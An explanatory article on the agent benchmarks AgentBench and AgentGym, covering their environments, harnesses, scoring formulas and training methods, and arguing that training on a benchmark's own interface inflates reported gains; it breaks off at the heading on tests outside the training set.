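# Agent benchmarks such as AgentBench and AgentGym: what they measure, and how training on the test interface inflates reported gains

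## Agents, environments and interfaces

An agent benchmark tests a language model on tasks that take several steps. The model receives a description of a situation, writes an action, receives the result as text and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. An agent is a language model working in this loop. An environment is the program the agent acts in, including its tasks, rules and scoring method. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines eight environments, including a database, a web shop and a household. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines fourteen and adds recorded solutions for training.

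Researchers often train agents on such recordings and then test them in the environments the recordings came from. Scores rise, sometimes steeply, but the score alone does not show whether the agent has become better at using tools or has only become familiar with the wording of the test.

### One household task, turn by turn

Both benchmarks include ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a text version of ALFRED, an older set of household tasks in a visual simulator. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "inspect the cd with the desklamp" as an example of an ALFWorld task. (ALFWorld's own template uses "examine"; "inspect" is one of the synonyms Gu and colleagues substituted.) To complete the task, the agent has to find a CD, pick it up and switch on a lamp while holding it. The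 illustrative run below follows ALFWorld's sentence templates, but the events and room layout are invented.

Before the first turn, the model receives a fixed instruction text. In AgentGym, this text describes the setting (an intelligent agent in a household), specifies the permitted reply formats and forbids any action not on the list of available actions. The model then receives a description of the room, which contains a bed 1, a desk 1, a drawer 1 and a drawer 2, followed by the task and the list of actions, which includes "go to bed 1", "go to desk 1", "inventory" and "look". The opening description covers only the furniture and doesn't reveal where the CD is.

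The model writes a thought, "The cd is likely on the desk", and an action, "go to desk 1". The program moves the agent and returns an observation: "On the desk 1, you see a desklamp 1, and a pencil 1." The CD isn't there, so the agent tries "go to drawer 1", finds the drawer closed, and writes "open drawer 1", which reveals cd 1. It then writes "take cd 1 from drawer 1", "go to desk 1" and "use desklamp 1". The program checks the success condition for this type of task, a lit lamp with the right object in hand, and returns a reward of 1.

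The ordered record of these thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory. This one has six actions. An agent that kept opening the wrong drawers would eventually reach the step limit, the maximum number of turns the test allows, and receive a reward of 0. Xi and colleagues stop household runs after 30 rounds, while Shridhar and colleagues allowed 50 steps when they trained their own agent, so a run that needs 40 steps can succeed in one set-up and fail in the other. The success rate is the share of test tasks that end with a reward of 1.

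### The interface and the harness

Behind the text, ALFWorld stores the room as a list of logical facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed. Each action is a rule that changes some of these facts. Opening the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open", and the rule would have the same effect under another name. The interface is everything through which the agent and this underlying system communicate: the instructions, the action names, the format of a call and the wording of the observations.

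One environment can have many interfaces. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses the same ALFWorld household with a quite different prompt. The prompt describes the model as a "home robot agent" with ten "skills", listed as patterns such as "go to [object]" and "heat [object] with [object]", and the model must return only a skill, with no thought before it. ALFWorld came with two interfaces from the start, one of them a visual simulator in which the agent receives images and a single "go to" becomes a series of small movements and turns.

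Interface choices can affect what an agent learns. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agent to pick from a list of valid commands. It quickly overfitted, without learning what objects are for or what conditions an action requires, and it solved no tasks when they moved it to the visual simulator. They then had it write commands word by word.

The harness is the code between the model and the environment. It controls what the model is shown at each step and how its replies are parsed. In the CD run, the harness extracts "go to desk 1" from the reply and passes only that to the household environment, leaving out the model's thought. If the model wrote "I'll walk over to the desk" instead, it would have the right idea but make no progress, because the reply contains no action in the required form. Liu and colleagues list "invalid format" and "invalid action" as separate reasons for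 a run to end, which is useful because a model can produce an invalid format even when it has chosen the right action.

### Thought, then action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of writing a thought before an action. An agent may produce any piece of language, called a thought, as well as the actions that the environment accepts. A thought does not change the environment and returns no observation. It is added to the text that the model receives at the next step, and can be a plan, a note on progress or a guess about where CDs are usually found. AgentGym uses this format in all its environments, and AgentBench also has the model reason in words before it acts.

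Early results on ALFWorld were strong. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, two worked examples per task type and tested it on 134 household games in rooms outside the training set. The best prompt with thoughts in its examples reached a success rate of 71%, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. An agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories per task type reached 37%.

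The six ReAct prompts in the same experiment differed only in which two of three worked examples they contained and in what order. With the model, household and format unchanged, the worst prompt scored 48%, 23 points below the best. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, and found that changes as small as synonyms in the examples could disrupt it. Both results concern examples in a prompt and older models, so they give reason to suspect, but do not show, that trained agents are similarly sensitive.

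### The formal picture

Liu et al. and Xi et al. both describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state, which in the household is the position of every object and the condition of every door and lamp. Each action leads to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent never receives the full state, only an observation of part of it. The household is partially observable because the agent can't see inside a closed drawer.

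Write $P$ for the description of the environment, $u$ for the task (with the opening description of the room), and $I$ for the description of the interface: the name of each action, what it does and how to call it. At turn $t$ the model produces a thought $h_t$ and an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, acts as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next thought and action given everything so far:

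$$(h_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid P, u, I, c_{t-1}), \qquad c_{t-1} = (h_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The run ends after $T$ turns, with $T$ no larger than the step limit $H$, and leaves a trajectory $\tau$. The environment assigns it an outcome $r(\tau)$, usually 0 or 1, though some environments give partial credit. For $N$ test tasks the score is the average:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\pi_\theta; E, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(\tau_k).$$

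The score depends on both the environment $E$ and the interface $I$. Gu and colleagues give the interface description its own symbol in the policy, while Xi and colleagues have a symbol for the environment but none for its interface. With a separate $I$, one can keep the household environment fixed, change the interface's wording and see whether the score changes.

### Two ways of training an agent

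Trajectory fine-tuning is training by imitation. A stronger model or a person works through tasks in the environment, the developers keep the runs that succeeded, and the model in training learns to reproduce them. Given a set $D$ of such trajectories, the training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,\tau)\sim D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid P, u, I, c_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid P, u, I, c_{t-1}, h_t) \Big].$$

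The formula trains the model to give as much probability as possible to each recorded thought, and to each recorded action given the thought before it. The model uses the observations as context but is not trained to imitate them. The reward does not appear in the formula; the developers used it earlier to filter the runs.

The training objective rewards the exact wording of the recorded reply. At the first turn of the CD run, it increases when the model assigns more probability to "go to desk 1", but not when the model assigns more to a phrase with the same meaning, such as "navigate to desk 1". Because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, raising the probability of the recorded phrase tends to lower that of the alternatives. For the household environment, Xi and colleagues collected 2,420 trajectories in their larger set, averaging about 13 rounds each, or roughly 32,000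 recorded turns. In these turns, the agent always uses "go to" to cross a room.

In reinforcement fine-tuning there is no recording to copy. The model acts in the environment itself, and the training makes the behaviour that led to reward more likely:

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\ \tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[ r(\tau) \big].$$

The expectation is now over trajectories from the policy instead of from $D$, so any route to the lit lamp counts, including routes that no teacher took. But the reward is sparse. The agent receives a single 1 at the end of six actions, and an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Shridhar and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 with a small network that had to write commands word by word. They put the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-word command at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$, and they abandoned reinforcement learning for imitation.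 A modern language model starts from a far better position, but Xi and colleagues still begin with imitation to give the agent basic competence before it explores. An agent trained by reinforcement still depends on the interface, because only the accepted action names have any effect during training and can lead to reward.

### The household or the string

ALFWorld's 134 "unseen" test tasks take place in rooms that are absent from the training set, so an agent cannot succeed by remembering where objects were during training. But the action names and sentence templates stay the same, so an agent that had memorised them would keep the full benefit in the new rooms.

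Shridhar and colleagues varied only the wording of the goals. They trained their agent on goals from templates, then tested it in the visual simulator on goals written by people, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that were new to it. Across all task types, success fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain much of the drop, since a small network from 2020 was unlikely to connect "chill" with "cool". It would not explain a similar drop in a current language model, which can connect "navigate to" with "go to" before any agent training.

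Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories of question answering with a Wikipedia search tool. They argued that this teaches a model how to look things up, a more general skill than memorising facts. They may well be right, but they tested the models on the same kind of question, through the same search tool. Gu and colleagues distinguish semantic learning, in which the agent picks actions for what they do, from the interface shortcut, in which it reproduces names and formats that went with success in the recordings. Training like this could have taught either. On the original interface, a household agent would produce "go to desk 1" and earn the reward in both cases, so its improvement after training doesn't show which it learned.

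## How AgentBench turns interaction into a score

AgentBench combines the household success rate with seven other results into an overall score. Those seven come from environments with different interfaces and, in several cases, a different measure of success. Liu and colleagues group the eight environments into code (an operating system, a database and a knowledge graph), games (a card game, lateral thinking puzzles and the household) and the web (shopping and browsing). They adapted the household, shopping and browsing environments from other researchers' published work and built the other five.

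### What the agent sees and does

In the operating-system environment, the agent has a real Ubuntu terminal. It sees the task and the output of its commands, truncated if long. In each of up to eight rounds, it can run bash commands, submit an answer, or declare the job finished. Some tasks are questions, such as how many users have a home directory outside /home, and others are operations, such as making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. A series of scripts then checks the agent's answer or the state of the system. An attempt succeeds only if every script passes, and the metric is the success rate.

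The database environment gives the agent a question or an instruction, a description of a table, and access to a MySQL database. Each turn, the agent writes one SQL statement or submits a final answer. For questions, the answer must match the reference exactly, apart from order. For insertions and updates, the harness computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the table's contents) and compares it with the hash of the table the correct statement would produce, so an unintended change anywhere in the table fails the task. The metric is again a success rate, averaged over questions, insertions and updates so that each type counts equally.

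A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. AgentBench uses Freebase, which has over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, far too many to describe in a prompt. To find out which instruments Minnesota-born Nobel laureates play, the agent has to explore the graph with seven tools. One lists the kinds of link attached to an entity, another follows a link, another intersects two sets of results. The agent may take 15 actions, and Liu and colleagues kept only questions that need at least five. The metric is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the correct answers that it found):

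$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If two instruments are correct and the agent returns both plus two wrong ones, $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Under a success rate, the same attempt would count as a failure.

The card game is Aquawar, from a student programming competition, in which each player commands four fish with different skills. The agent sees the rules, the skills and the state of the battle, then picks a fish, a type of attack and a target. In one version of the game, it also guesses the identity of the opponent's hidden fish. It plays against a simple scripted opponent and loses at once if it fails to produce a legal move in five tries. The metric is a reward equal to 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate (damage inflicted as a share of total health). An agent that loses every match but inflicts half the possible damage scores 15 out of 100.

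In a lateral thinking puzzle, the agent gets a strange story and asks questions to work out its explanation. The host, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo, has the explanation and replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". One explanation involves people who go to an abandoned building at night to count its steps and find the next day that it has no stairs. The dataset splits this explanation into five key points, so an agent that has recovered two of them by the end of its last round, typically the 25th, has a "game progress" of 40%.

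The household task works much like the CD run, with a list of allowed actions and a success rate as the score. AgentBench's harness is more forgiving of misformatted replies than the one in the CD run, because it replaces them with the allowed action closest in wording, as measured by BLEU. It is stricter about repetition and ends the run as a failure after three identical outputs in a row.

The shop, WebShop, contains about a million products scraped from Amazon. The agent sees a text version of each page and a list of buttons, and may search with its own keywords or click a button. The run ends when it buys something. Since several products may suit a request, the metric is a reward with partial credit:

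$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + \mathbb{1}[\text{price within limit}]}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}.$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right type of product and lower for a poor match. Suppose the customer wants two attributes and one option, such as a size. An agent buys the right type of product at an acceptable price, but it has only one of the attributes and is the wrong size. The agent scores $(1+0+1)/(2+1+1) = 0.5$.

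AgentBench tests web browsing with Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human sessions on real websites. The agent sees part of a page's code, the task and the actions so far. It picks an element from a multiple-choice list that a small language model has narrowed down, and chooses whether to click, type or select. The metric is the step success rate, the share of steps at which both the element and the operation match the human recording. A wrong choice doesn't affect later steps, because the next step starts from the next recorded page. This is hardly interaction in the sense of the other seven environments, and it makes the models look better than scoring whole tasks would. In 2023 even the best model got every step right in fewer than 10% of tasks.

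A score of 60 therefore means different things in different AgentBench environments. In the household environment, it means the agent completed 60% of its tasks. In the shopping environment, an agent could score 60 without making a single fully correct purchase.

### The test protocol

AgentBench has a development split of 269 tasks and a test split of 1,091. The splits are small because each task takes many turns. Liu and colleagues estimate about 5 turns for a database or shopping task, 30 for a card game and 35 for a household task, which comes to roughly 13,000 model calls for one pass through the test split. As a result, some environments have very few tasks. The card game has 20 and the household environment has 50, so each household task changes the success rate by two percentage points. GPT-4 completed 39 of the 50 household tasks, a success rate of 78% with a 95% margin of error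 of roughly 11 points either way.

The prompt usually includes instructions and a worked demonstration. The household environment has one demonstration for each of its six task types, web browsing has three, and the knowledge graph has one because models without it produced almost nothing relevant. The model writes its thought and its action in the same turn. Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0, so the model always takes the most probable continuation and a repeated run should give the same result. They don't allow second attempts or a search over alternative plans.

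The harness also limits how much of the conversation the model receives. When the conversation exceeds about 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the harness keeps the first message, drops the oldest of the others until the rest fits, and adds a notice of how many messages were omitted. Late in a long run, an agent may no longer have a record of which cupboards it has already searched. This rule may cause some failures that look like poor memory, and models with much longer contexts no longer need it.

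### Five ways for an attempt to end

Liu and colleagues record one of five outcomes for every attempt. "Completed" means that the attempt ended normally, whether or not the result was right. "Context limit exceeded" means that the history outgrew the model's context window, which happened only with two older OpenAI models limited to 2,048 tokens. "Invalid format" means that the reply did not follow the prescribed form. "Invalid action" means that the reply followed the form but named an action outside the permitted set or gave an action the wrong parameters. "Task limit exceeded" means that the agent used up its turns or kept repeating itself.

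"Completed" means that a run ended normally, which doesn't always mean that the agent succeeded. In the operating system tasks, 75% of attempts across all the models ended normally, but the average success rate was only 10.8% because most of these attempts ended with a wrong submission. In the household tasks, the two figures are almost the same, 13.1% and 13.0%, because a run ends normally only when the agent reaches the goal.

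In one database task, GPT-4 had to change the capacity listed for the Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It correctly explained that this needs an UPDATE statement, wrote a generic template, and named the right table, column and condition in prose. But it never combined them into a finished statement, and it left out the required "Action" label. Liu and colleagues suspect that models repeat output patterns from their training and overlook the instructions. Across the whole benchmark, models failed mainly because they ran out of turns, but in the database and card game tasks the most common cause was invalid format.

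### From eight numbers to one

A plain average of the eight scores would give most influence to the environments with high scores, above all web shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average that all 27 models of the 2023 study reached in that environment, and then average the eight ratios. If $s_e(m)$ is the score of model $m$ in environment $e$ and $\bar{s}_e$ is the 2023 average, the overall score is

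$$\mathrm{OA}(m) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8}\frac{s_e(m)}{\bar{s}_e}.$$

A model that matched the 2023 average on every task would score 1. GPT-4 scored highest at the time, and its score is calculated as follows.

| Environment | Metric | Test tasks | 2023 average | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | success rate | 144 | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 |
| Database | success rate | 300 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 |
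| Knowledge graph | F1 | 150 | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 |
| Card game | reward | 20 | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | game progress | 50 | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 |
| Household | success rate | 50 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | reward | 200 | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | step success rate | 177 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 |

The eight ratios add up to 32.06, for an average of 4.01. The next best model of 2023, Claude 2, scored 2.49, and the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96.

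The division fixes the problem with web shopping but gives the puzzles too much weight. The average puzzle score was only 3.5, so ten more points on the puzzles raise the overall score by 0.36, while ten more points in web shopping raise it by 0.04. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, with more than a third of that coming from the puzzles, a set of 50 tasks in which GPT-3.5-turbo acts as host and helps judge progress.

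This affects at least one of the paper's findings. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B share the same base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with OpenAI's models that users had shared. Vicuna scored 0.93 and Llama 0.77, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that high-quality training conversations help. But 0.29 of Vicuna's score comes from 8% game progress in the puzzles, where Llama scored 0. Without the puzzles, Llama leads 0.88 to 0.74, though its score depends just as heavily on the card game, which has 20 tasks. The finding may still be right, but the overall scores are weak evidence for it.

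Liu and colleagues froze the 2023 averages so that new models could be added without changing existing scores. The 2024 conference version added two, Claude 3 Opus with 3.11 and GLM-4 with 2.89. But scores are still multiples of the 2023 averages of 27 models, most of them small and open, and the old weights determine how much each improvement counts. Claude 3 Opus scored 20 points more than GPT-4 on the database environment and 33 points less on the shopping environment. The database gain adds 0.19 to the overall score and the shopping loss subtracts 0.14, so Claude 3 Opus comes out ahead on these two environments together. For the same reason, a rise in the overall score after training is hard to interpret without knowing which environments it came from.

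### What the tasks can and cannot reveal

Liu and colleagues intend the tasks to test instruction following, coding, knowledge acquisition, logical reasoning and common sense. Success requires some mixture of these. An agent that finds an answer in Freebase has chosen a sensible sequence of queries and used the results, and one that finishes a household task has kept track of a goal over dozens of turns.

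How far such a success should carry over to other settings depends on the environment. People use Bash and SQL daily outside the benchmark, so an agent that has only become fluent in them has still gained something useful. But "go to desk 1" in the household environment and "click[Buy Now]" in the shopping environment are conventions of two simulators, and fluency in them alone is useless elsewhere. AgentBench cannot detect when an agent has learned only these conventions, because it has one interface per environment. Later tests rename the actions to detect this.

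Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A low score may reflect poor planning or a missing label, and the five outcomes separate these only in part, because an agent that misunderstands the call format may also use up its turns without finishing the task. The scores also hardly reflect how an agent reaches its result. A household agent that finds the CD on its first try gets the same reward as one that searches every drawer first. The terminal scripts check the result of the task but not necessarily what else the agent changed. The web browsing task tests each step separately, so it cannot show whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

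### Later versions and recent scores

The 2024 conference version cut web browsing from 177 tasks to 100, which reduced the test split to 1,014. It also made all the data public, including the test split, which the 2023 version had withheld. Since then, developers have been able to train on the test tasks, by accident or on purpose. In August 2024, Liu and colleagues announced VisualAgentBench, a companion benchmark for models that also process images.

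The largest change came on 10 October 2025, when the project's page introduced AgentBench FC (function calling). In this version, the model returns a structured record with the name of a function and its arguments, instead of free text that the harness has to parse. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside a framework for reinforcement fine-tuning. AgentBench FC keeps five of the eight environments (the operating system, the database, the knowledge graph, the household and the shop) and drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. In the household, the agent now calls a single tool and enters its action as the argument. It still chooses that action from the list of available actions, so the format has changed more than the actions themselves.

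Zhang and colleagues also score differently, reporting a success rate for each of the five environments and taking a plain average without the 2023 weights. They run every evaluation four times at a temperature of 0.8. Among general models not trained on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 58.2% in its "thinking" mode and 57.4% without it. GPT-5 reached 52.2% and the open model DeepSeek-R1 49.3%. The newest model in the comparison is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the figures don't directly measure the models of late 2026.

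Nor can one set them beside the scores of 2023. GPT-4 had 61.1 in the shop in 2023 and GPT-5 had 33.7 in 2025, but the first number is a reward with partial credit and the second a success rate. The household is a more interesting case, because both versions report a success rate there:

| Model | Version | Household success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | original, 2023 | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | function calling, 2025 | 28.3% |
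| GPT-5 | function calling, 2025 | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | function calling, 2025 | 73.6% |

GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4 at finding a CD and switching on a lamp. The call format and temperature changed between the two versions of the test. The original prompt also included a complete solved example of the same task type, while most models in the newer test were given none. The figures don't show how much each change contributed, but together such changes can affect scores more than two years of progress in the models.

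The highest scores in the function-calling version come from smaller models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 37.2% to 70.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B rose from 27.2% to 67.7%. In April 2026 these two were still at the top of the function-calling table in Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard*, an independent tracker. Zhang and colleagues had trained both models in the same five environments used in the test, with the same function calls.

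## How AgentGym combines training and testing

AgentBench was originally only a test, and training in its environments came later. Xi and colleagues planned AgentGym for both training and testing from the start. They wanted an agent that first imitates recorded solutions and then improves through its own attempts in many environments. AgentGym therefore provides environments that respond while the agent trains, a large stock of tasks, a set of recorded solutions and a test. The agent trains and takes the test through the same code.

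### One route to every environment

The fourteen environments depend on different and partly conflicting software, so each runs as a separate service. Programs send it HTTP requests to create a copy of the environment, get the current observation, list the available actions, carry out an action or reset. A client wraps these requests in ordinary functions, and a controller passes text between the model and the client. Xi and colleagues use the same controller to collect trajectories and to train and evaluate agents.

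The agent always replies in the ReAct format, but each environment has its own action names. In WebShop, a shopping simulator that AgentBench also uses, the prompt asks for a thought starting with "I think" and an action of the form search[keywords] or click[value]. An invalid action does nothing. One task asks for black men's trousers in size large for less than $50. A trained agent searches for them, clicks a product code, then "black", "large" and "Buy Now", and receives a reward of 1. Earlier in its training, the same agent buys a pair for $63.05 without choosing a colour or size, and receives 0.

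Within each environment, Xi and colleagues used the same prompt template to record solutions by people and commercial models and to evaluate the finished agents. An agent trained on the shop recordings has therefore seen the test's instructions, action format and page layout before, and only the product it has to buy is new.

### Tasks for training and tasks for testing

In 2024, Xi and colleagues counted 20,509 instructions, or task descriptions, of 89 types. Corrected counts for two environments bring the total to 20,494 in the 2025 conference version. Many instructions come from existing datasets. Simple rules generated others, such as by picking a product from the shop and describing it. Where tasks were scarce, as with the weather and film tools, language models wrote new ones and people checked that they were solvable.

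Xi and colleagues set aside 1,160 instructions as a test set, AgentEval. For training, they released AgentTraj, which has 6,130 successful trajectories from eleven environments, and AgentTraj-L, which extends it to 14,485. They treat the results of training on AgentTraj-L as the upper limit of what imitation alone can achieve. The table uses the 2025 figures.

| Environment | Kind of task | Instructions | Test tasks | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L |
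|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | online shopping | 6,910 | 200 | 1,000 | 3,930 |
| ALFWorld | household | 3,827 | 200 | 500 | 2,420 |
| SciWorld | school science experiments | 2,320 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,120 |
| BIRD | database queries | 3,200 | 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| TextCraft | crafting items as in Minecraft | 544 | 100 | 300 | 374 |
| BabyAI | moving through a grid world | 900 | 90 | 400 | 810 |
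| MAZE | finding a way through a maze | 240 | 25 | 100 | 215 |
| Wordle | guessing a five-letter word | 980 | 25 | 500 | 955 |
| Weather | queries to a weather tool | 331 | 20 | 160 | 311 |
| Movie | queries to a film database | 235 | 20 | 100 | 215 |
| TODOList | managing a to-do list | 155 | 20 | 70 | 135 |
| WebArena | realistic websites | 812 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Academia | queries about research papers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
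| Sheet | editing a spreadsheet | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the six smallest test sets, one task accounts for five percentage points of the score. BIRD is barely an agent task, because the model gets only one round to write its query.

In eight environments, the number of test tasks plus the number of trajectories in AgentTraj-L exactly equals the total number of instructions, which suggests that every instruction not used for testing went into training. An agent therefore can't succeed by memorising the solution to a test task. The separation between training and test tasks is weaker where many instructions were derived from a few originals (all 331 weather questions come from 20), and training and testing use the same interface.

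For the recordings in MAZE, Wordle, SciWorld and BIRD, the correct actions came from a solver or an existing dataset, and GPT-4-Turbo only added a thought before each one. In the other seven environments, commercial models and human annotators worked through the tasks, and Xi and colleagues filtered the results by reward and correctness. Of the 1,000 shop trajectories in AgentTraj, models produced 700 and people produced 300.

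### AgentEvol, step by step

Imitation limits an agent to what its teachers happened to record. AgentEvol, which the 2025 version renames AgentSTaR, adds attempts of the agent's own. Xi and colleagues ran it mainly on Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the model on AgentTraj, mixed with ordinary conversation data so that it keeps its general command of language. The result is the base agent.
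2. Let the agent attempt a wider set of instructions in the same eleven environments, once each, with the test tasks excluded.
3. Keep the attempts that earned the full reward, discard the rest, and add the original AgentTraj recordings.
4. Train on this collection, starting again from the initial agent instead of the latest one. Then return to step 2 with the new agent, for four iterations in all.

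The derivation treats success as an event to make more probable. Let $O=1$ mean that an attempt succeeds, and let $q$ be any probability distribution over trajectories. Then

$$\log P_{\pi_\theta}(O=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O=1\mid\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\tau)\big),$$

where the KL term measures how far $q$ lies from the agent's own behaviour. The algorithm raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. With the agent fixed, the best choice of $q$ is proportional to $p(O=1\mid\tau)\,\pi_{\theta_m}(\tau)$. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this is simply the agent's present behaviour with the failures deleted. With $q$ fixed, the best new agent is the one that gives the remaining trajectories the highest probability:

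$$\theta_{m+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta_m}}\big[\, r(\tau)\,\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

The agent learns to imitate its own successful attempts. The formula contains the same log-probability term as trajectory fine-tuning, and each successful attempt adds another example of the original action names.

Exploration helps mainly because it adds new tasks. When Xi and colleagues restricted it to the instructions already used for imitation, the shop score rose from 66.5 to 70.0, compared with 77.0 with the wider set. In TextCraft, the restricted version reached 49.0 and the full version 65.0. Making three attempts per instruction instead of one improved scores only slightly. Restarting each round of training from the initial agent mattered more. Training each new agent from the previous one gave quick gains but often lower scores in later rounds, probably because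 of overfitting.

### The 2024 results

The main experiment covered the eleven environments with training data. "Small" and "large" imitation refer to AgentTraj and AgentTraj-L. Scores are average rewards for SciWorld and BabyAI and success rates for the other nine, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Environment | Llama-2-Chat-7B, untrained | Small imitation | Large imitation | AgentEvol | GPT-4-Turbo |
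|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 2.0 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| SciWorld | 0.8 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| BabyAI | 0.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| TextCraft | 0.0 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| BIRD | 1.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| MAZE | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 68.0 |
| Wordle | 0.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Weather | 0.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 80.0 |
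| Movie | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| TODOList | 0.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

Xi and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the best models of the time. That is generous for the whole table, since GPT-4-Turbo leads in seven of the eleven environments, often by a wide margin. The trained agent leads in the other four: the shop, the household, SciWorld and BabyAI.

The amount of training data doesn't explain where the agent does well. BIRD has the most recordings in AgentTraj, 2,000, but training on them raised the agent's score only from 1.5 to 8.0. Writing a correct database query depends heavily on skills acquired before agent training, and a small model from 2023 mostly lacked them.

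Most of the improvement came from imitation. AgentEvol beats large-scale imitation by 3 points in WebShop, or six tasks out of 200, which could be chance because each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. In SciWorld, AgentEvol scores 38.0 and large-scale imitation scores 74.5, probably because the SciWorld recordings follow the simulator's own solutions, while an exploring agent can add only the successes it finds.

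### The WebShop comparison

The most striking contrast in the table is in the shop, where a trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 76.5% and GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.5%. GPT-4-Turbo was not fine-tuned on the trajectories, though its prompt included a few worked examples that showed the format. The trained agent had no examples in its prompt, but it had learned from 1,000 recordings and then from its own purchases in the same shop.

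Some of GPT-4-Turbo's low score comes from the metric. AgentBench gives partial credit for a nearly right product, and the original GPT-4 scored 61.1 under that metric. AgentGym counts only full successes, so an agent that finds the right trousers but doesn't select "large" gets no credit.

The shop allows ten rounds. Xi and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo used 8.2 on average and the AgentEvol agent used 5.1. A successful purchase can take as few as five, as with the trousers, so many of GPT-4-Turbo's runs probably reached the limit before it bought anything. Slow searching could explain this, as could trouble with the required format, which several untrained agents have in such tests.

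Commercial models supplied 3,430 of the shop trajectories in AgentTraj-L, and only 6,710 instructions remain once the test tasks are removed. If each trajectory solves a different task in full, these models solved about half of the available tasks. At a success rate of 15.5%, one attempt per task would have produced only about 1,000 trajectories. The models may have had several attempts at each task, or more help than in the test. Either way, 15.5% looks like an underestimate of what commercial models of the time could do in this shop.

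After the same training, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, an open coding model with only 1.3 billion parameters, scored 67.5% on the shopping task, about four times GPT-4-Turbo's score. The task is probably not very demanding for an agent that knows the routine of searching, choosing the options and buying, since such a small coding model is unlikely to be that much better than GPT-4-Turbo at shopping in general.

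The learned routine is useful to a company that runs this shop and never changes its interface. For that company, the comparison is the right one, and the small trained model is better and cheaper. The result also shows that a weak model can learn to carry out a sequence of dependent steps, which it could not do before training. The comparison can't show how much of the 61-point gap would remain on another website, or in the same shop with different action names. Gu and colleagues later tested AgentGym with renamed actions.

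AgentLM-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a different collection of trajectories, scored 36.5% in the shopping environment and 71.0% in the household one, but 4.0% in TextCraft and 0.5 in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute its weakness in TextCraft and SciWorld to missing training data. If so, little of what it learned from agent training carried over to unfamiliar environments.

The conference version tested three newer models that were available by 2025. On the shopping task, Qwen2.5-Max scored 35.0%, GPT-4o 21.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.0%. DeepSeek-R1 solved every Wordle puzzle in the same evaluation, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low shopping score.

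### Tests outside the training set

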